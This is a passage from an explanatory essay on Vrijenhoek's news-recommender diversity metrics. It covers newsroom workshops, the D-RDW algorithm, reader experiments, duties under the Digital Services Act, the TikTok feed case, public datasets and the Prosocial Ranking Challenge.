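| Page 9 | Who gets the paper's lingerie photos | Only people who have viewed them before |

Only the first two of the seven metrics use RADio's divergence, and none measures political viewpoints or minority voices, which were central to the original proposal. When the group discussed political representation, one participant said it was not the newspaper's job to give every party equal time. Ekstra Bladet sees its role as challenging authority, and the group mostly cared about offering a good mix of the newspaper's content. Letting a newsroom define diversity can therefore produce useful metrics with little connection to democratic theory.

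Even these metrics were hard to use. The dataset did not show which articles the newspaper had produced itself, so the researchers used the paywall label instead. Participants usually read the charts correctly but were not confident in their readings. One asked what they could do if a recommender performed badly.

The definitions also depended on other vague ideas. The group had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but rejected that definition when they saw the results. They decided instead that an article was newsworthy if its topic mattered at the time. Drones, for example, were a niche topic until some appeared over Copenhagen, and then any story about them was breaking news. A recommender would need an up-to-date list of such topics, but the participants insisted that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would maintain one. They suggested using AI, but they also wanted to understand every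 metric fully, and Vrijenhoek sees a tension between the two.

The workshops ended with a prototype and a list of further work, so they don't show whether the metrics would improve a live site. They brought departments together, and some participants said they had never spoken to colleagues from other departments before. The deliberately simple prototype also helped participants explain what they had meant.

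### Consciously imperfect metrics

That experience supports the thesis's conclusion, where Vrijenhoek calls for "consciously imperfect solutions" that people can improve over time and whose limitations everyone involved understands and accepts. She would rather have a simple metric that a newsroom can criticise than a language model it does not understand, though she thinks such models could help label articles if researchers test them carefully. She also wants newsrooms to develop the systems themselves, working with technical teams and academics over the long term.

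Vrijenhoek acknowledges that the work rests on Western European ideas about the media, that the workshops involved one tabloid, and that it is unknown whether the metrics would change what people read.

Her position makes most sense for a score that people discuss in a meeting, where an error can start a useful argument. An error in a score that controls the ranking affects every reader. Some simplifications are also too far from the original idea to be useful, such as the minority-voice proxy, which does not measure minority voices even when its users know it is imperfect.

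### An algorithm with targets

Other researchers have already built diversity goals into recommenders. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes random walks through a network linking readers to the articles they clicked. Each walk goes from a reader to an article, then to another reader of that article, then to another article that person clicked. From the articles it reaches, the algorithm selects 20 that meet targets set in advance. In the test, 15% of each list had to mention only governing parties or their supporters, 15% only opposition parties, 15% both, 15% independent or foreign parties, and 40% no party. There were also targets for sentiment.

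Li and colleagues tested it on data from 15,339 Ekstra Bladet users. They also re-ranked the output of neural models such as LSTUR to meet the same targets. Because the supply was so uneven, they wanted high divergence from it on Activation and Representation, and low Fragmentation:

| System | Activation | Representation | Fragmentation | Calibration (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.190 | 0.372 | 0.610 | 0.433 |
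| LSTUR, re-ranked | 0.282 | 0.546 | 0.612 | 0.444 |
| D-RDW | 0.374 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.407 |

The results show that an editor can set a target and an algorithm can meet it. The higher Representation score comes mostly from the targets, since re-ranking LSTUR had nearly the same effect. D-RDW's clearer advantages were lower Fragmentation and lower energy use, less than 1% of what the neural models needed for training. Its area under the curve was 0.554, against 0.549 to 0.564 for the neural models, but this measures how well it predicts clicks before it applies the targets. The test did not measure how many clicks the final lists would lose.

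Li and colleagues present D-RDW as a deliberative recommender, but their sentiment targets are hard to reconcile with the low Activation that Vrijenhoek and colleagues expect of the deliberative model. About 12% of the articles in the dataset had strongly positive or negative sentiment, while the target was 40%. Li and colleagues interpret deliberation as requiring a range of emotions, and they say theirs is only one possible version. Still, this means a recommender can be called deliberative whether it favors emotional articles or avoids them.

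Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron adapted RADio to framing, the angle from which an article presents an issue, such as economics or morality, in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025). Their recommender increased readers' exposure to previously unclicked frames by up to 50%. The software that labelled the frames was right 67% of the time on its main test and 53% on Portuguese news, so some of the measured variety may come from labelling errors.

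### Did readers change?

These tests measure what a system recommends, not how the recommendations affect readers. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, tested two of the DART ideas on 715 people in the Netherlands. Participants used an experimental news app to read about a proposed transgender law and then voted on it. The researchers created six versions by combining low or high emotional language in the articles with a low, medium or high presence of alternative voices.

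They measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups and political participation. After they controlled for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, the effects were very small at best. *It ain't easy* also found that extreme diversification may make readers less satisfied.

The direct test of Activation and Alternative Voices covered one session and one law, so it can't rule out effects that build up over months of reading. Vrijenhoek adds that the researchers had difficulty deciding how to represent an alternative voice, so a weak result could partly reflect a poor representation. In another experiment with a purpose-built news app, diverse recommendations were associated with greater tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservative users. But the direct test gives little reason to expect that a better score on either metric will noticeably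 change readers' attitudes or political participation in the short term.

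## What does the argument mean for the Digital Services Act and for aligning recommender systems?

Vrijenhoek's thesis concerns recommenders that news organisations build for their own articles. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, and its rules on recommenders mainly affect social media. Vrijenhoek distinguishes the two kinds of recommender herself and says only that some of her findings may also be relevant to social media.

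She gives several reasons for the limit. Platforms know a lot about their users but don't produce what they recommend. News organisations control their own articles but know little about most of their readers. A news site also usually offers a short overview of what is important, while a social media feed can be endless, and the company wants people to keep scrolling.

These differences would affect her metrics. When a newspaper's recommendations match its supply of articles, they match a selection its editors made. On a platform, the supply is whatever users have posted, so there is less reason to treat it as a standard. RADio's rank weights also suit a short list better than an endless feed. In a session of 200 videos, the first ten would get about half of the weight, even if the app showed all 200 one at a time.

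Vrijenhoek's analysis of the DSA, written with van Drunen, is about researchers' access to data. She doesn't propose using her metrics in the risk assessments that the law requires, so applying them there is an inference from her work.

### What the DSA requires

The final text, which the Council of the EU adopted in 2022, contains five main duties that concern recommenders. Four of them apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

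| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except most micro and small companies | Explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including the influence of recommender design |
| 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
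| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them |

Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions why they suggest certain information, including which criteria matter most. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls this some progress, because platforms had published few details about their recommendations.

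But a list of parameters doesn't show what a system recommends. If Article 27 applied to newspapers, a newspaper could describe LSTUR and NRMS, the two models compared on MIND, in the same words, and the disclosure would hide the same differences between them that an accuracy score does.

Article 38 doesn't guarantee diversity either. A platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts, which would still reward engagement. Many users would also never see the alternative, since most don't change their recommender settings.

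### What could a divergence metric add?

The risks listed in Article 34 include negative effects on media freedom and pluralism, civic discourse and elections. Platforms must consider whether and how the design of their recommenders influences these risks. A divergence metric could help by separating the effect of the ranking from the effect of the supply. Suppose 10% of the election posts a platform could show a user come from local newspapers, but only 2% of the posts it recommends do. The ranking has reduced the newspapers' share.

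Article 38 requires each very large platform to offer a version without profiling, so an auditor could also measure how far the personalised feed differs from that version in topics or sources. The auditor could repeat the measurement after each major update, and separately for different countries or age groups.

A metric could not determine whether a difference is harmful, because the DSA sets no target for how much space each party or news source should get and doesn't specify which model of democracy a platform should follow. A newsroom can base such choices on its editorial mission. If platforms chose their own targets, they could pick ones they already met. If a regulator chose them, a public authority would gain influence over the political content people see.

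*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose 21 authors include Vrijenhoek and Helberger, raises a similar problem. The paper notes that regulators already monitor metrics in environmental and media-monopoly policy. For recommenders, however, it finds no set of metrics that would suit every system, and it asks what would count as an "acceptable" value. Comparisons over time or between groups therefore seem more useful for the DSA than a score against an ideal, because they can reveal a change that needs explaining without requiring agreement on the perfect feed.

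Stray and colleagues also called the draft DSA's approach narrow because it dealt with harms rather than benefits, and mostly with systems that companies had already built. They contrasted it with a German law that requires platforms to meet certain content diversity obligations.

### The TikTok finding

A case against TikTok shows how a regulator might examine repetition in a feed. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced that TikTok appeared to have broken the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more TikTok's algorithm recommends similar ones. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The preliminary findings cover both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did to reduce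 it.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, so they don't establish that the company broke the law. They concern mental health, not political diversity, so they are little help in predicting how the Commission would judge a feed that neglected some viewpoints.

The case is still relevant to measurement. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are harmless individually but may cause problems when repeated. The report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. It cites the number of videos removed for breaking the rules as evidence that TikTok's measures work, but dispersion applies to videos that follow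 the rules. The number of removals therefore can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

A divergence metric could measure this more directly, but only with the right comparison. Suppose half of the videos a teenager has watched are about sadness, and so are half of the next recommendations. The distance between the recommendations and the viewing history is 0, which is ideal under the liberal model. But if such videos make up only 2% of other teenagers' recommendations, the feed is very unusual compared with theirs, at a distance of about 0.51 (ignoring rank weights).

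Even the second score would leave out the order of the videos, so five in a row on the same theme would count the same as five spread over an hour. For this risk, a simple count of consecutive similar videos might be more useful than RADio.

### Whose job is it to provide the data?

Finding problems on existing platforms is easier than building an alternative, which requires suitable training data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that states have a responsibility to help provide this data. They start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under this article, they write, states must refrain from censorship and, as the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity, ensure that news organisations can offer a range of perspectives and that the public can receive them.

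States have traditionally supported media diversity through subsidies, limits on media concentration and public broadcasters. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek extend the argument for this support to recommenders, since these now influence which perspectives reach people. News organisations need good data to build recommenders that support diversity, but a commercial publisher has little incentive to produce that data for everyone else. Public datasets would also make newsrooms less dependent on Microsoft and other large technology companies.

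A duty to protect diversity is easier to establish than a duty to fund datasets, because states can support diversity in many ways. Article 10 therefore seems to justify public spending on data without requiring it.

The data would also be hard to collect. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want news about public issues, labeled by topic, viewpoint, format and style. They also want data that follows many regular readers over a long period and records which social groups those readers belong to. No single dataset could meet every need, because political disputes and minority groups differ between countries and change over time. Privacy is another difficulty. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek commend MIND for recording little about its users, but the data they want could include readers' political leanings.

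They found that three EU laws left the gap open in 2025:

- Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers study platforms' risks. They could use it to examine the diversity of platforms' training data, but probably not to get data for building alternatives.
- The Data Act's access duties cover connected devices and requests from public authorities.
- The Data Governance Act covers the re-use of data held by public bodies but exempts public broadcasters and cultural institutions, which are the public bodies most likely to have suitable material.

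The European Commission has also supported a shared "media data space", announcing a grant of €8 million in 2022. The data space could help news organisations use common formats and exchange data. But readers' behaviour depends on each site's layout, algorithm and goals, so patterns in the combined data would be hard to interpret.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think public broadcasters are well placed to fill the gap by publishing datasets. They have varied archives, several already run recommenders, and some have a legal duty to promote access to diverse information. EU law doesn't prevent this, though regulating public broadcasters remains mostly a national matter. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents them, could coordinate the work. People would still argue over the labels, given how much staff at Dutch public organisations disagreed about what diversity means.

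One objection is that state involvement could threaten editorial freedom. A government that funds a dataset might influence which viewpoints and groups the labels cover, and so what developers can train a recommender to detect. The best reply is that the proposal gives newsrooms an additional resource without telling them what to recommend. They could ignore the dataset, add their own labels or use several datasets. And a private company, Microsoft, already shapes much of the research through its MIND dataset. This reply works well only where public broadcasters are independent of the government.

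### Engagement as a proxy

Even with better data, developers would still have to decide what the system should aim for. Researchers call this a problem of alignment, or making an AI system do what its designers and users intend when nobody can specify the right action for every situation. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues treat engagement as a proxy, defining it as behaviour during normal use that people expect to correlate with value to users, the platform or others.

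The Ekstra Bladet interviews showed that clicks can mislead, and the error may differ between groups. If older people read more slowly, for example, a system that treats reading time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how much they like its recommendations. But developers who reject engagement still need another goal. A rule against false news, for instance, doesn't determine which true stories a reader should see. Vrijenhoek's metrics are one attempt to supply such a goal.

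Companies also use surveys. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and companies commonly train models to predict the answers to such questions. Stray and colleagues see this as an emerging method of alignment, but the predicted answers are still proxies, and respondents may say what makes them look good. Surveys also focus on individual satisfaction. They could easily miss that a minority's views had disappeared from everyone's feed, because users may not notice that something they never saw is missing.

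Sweden's public broadcaster asks editors to rate each story's importance, public service value and lifespan. These ratings bring editorial judgement directly into the system, but they require regular manual work, and staff at Ekstra Bladet did not expect anyone there to do it.

The paper also describes how a company might make a news recommender more politically diverse. The team would choose a metric (the paper cites Vrijenhoek's early ones among the options), change the ranking and test it on a small group of users. If the change worked, they would limit how much later updates could reduce diversity. But the plan assumes that users see too little variety and that seeing more would make them more tolerant, and the evidence for both is mixed. The paper therefore recommends monitoring effects such as polarization as well as the recommendations themselves.

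### Does changing the feed change people?

Jonathan Stray, the paper's lead author, later helped to test this in a large field experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people in the US saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. It randomly assigned participants to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

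- One moved constructive posts up.
- One moved constructive posts up and hostile or outraged posts down.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected to appeal to both parties' supporters.
- One added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, up to 15% of the feed.

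Across all five versions, the researchers' index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Two of the versions, the one that added news and the one that also moved hostile posts down, had statistically significant effects on their own.

The effects on use were small too. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. So a platform may be able to pursue a social goal without losing much engagement. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most social media use is on phones.

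The evidence for reduced hostility is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. But they had planned the combined analysis in advance, and the estimates for all five versions were in the same direction. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points.

The version that added news is the most relevant to Vrijenhoek's work. Its designers wanted people to know more about current events, and an exposure metric would have recorded more news from more sources. But the researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge. Hostility between parties fell slightly, while participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. An exposure metric would not have revealed any of these effects. Together with the weak results for Activation and Alternative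 Voices in the Dutch experiment, these findings are a good reason not to treat a more diverse feed as proof that readers are better informed or more tolerant.

Exposure is nevertheless much easier to measure. A newsroom can calculate an exposure score for every update, while *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* needed months of surveys and thousands of participants. Its last survey was answered by 3,739 people, compared with 16,823 at the start. Exposure is also easier to attribute to the recommender, because many other things in people's lives affect their knowledge and attitudes.

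For some goals, exposure is enough. A newspaper that wants to give minority groups a fair hearing can succeed even if readers don't change their minds. The public's right under Article 10 to receive a range of perspectives doesn't depend on changing minds either. But a newsroom that wants to improve knowledge or tolerance also needs evidence about its readers.

Measuring those effects doesn't mean a system should optimise for them. A recommender designed to change political attitudes would steer people more directly than one designed to show them a range of views. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions. A newsroom could instead set goals for exposure and occasionally study its readers to check whether those goals are worth keeping.
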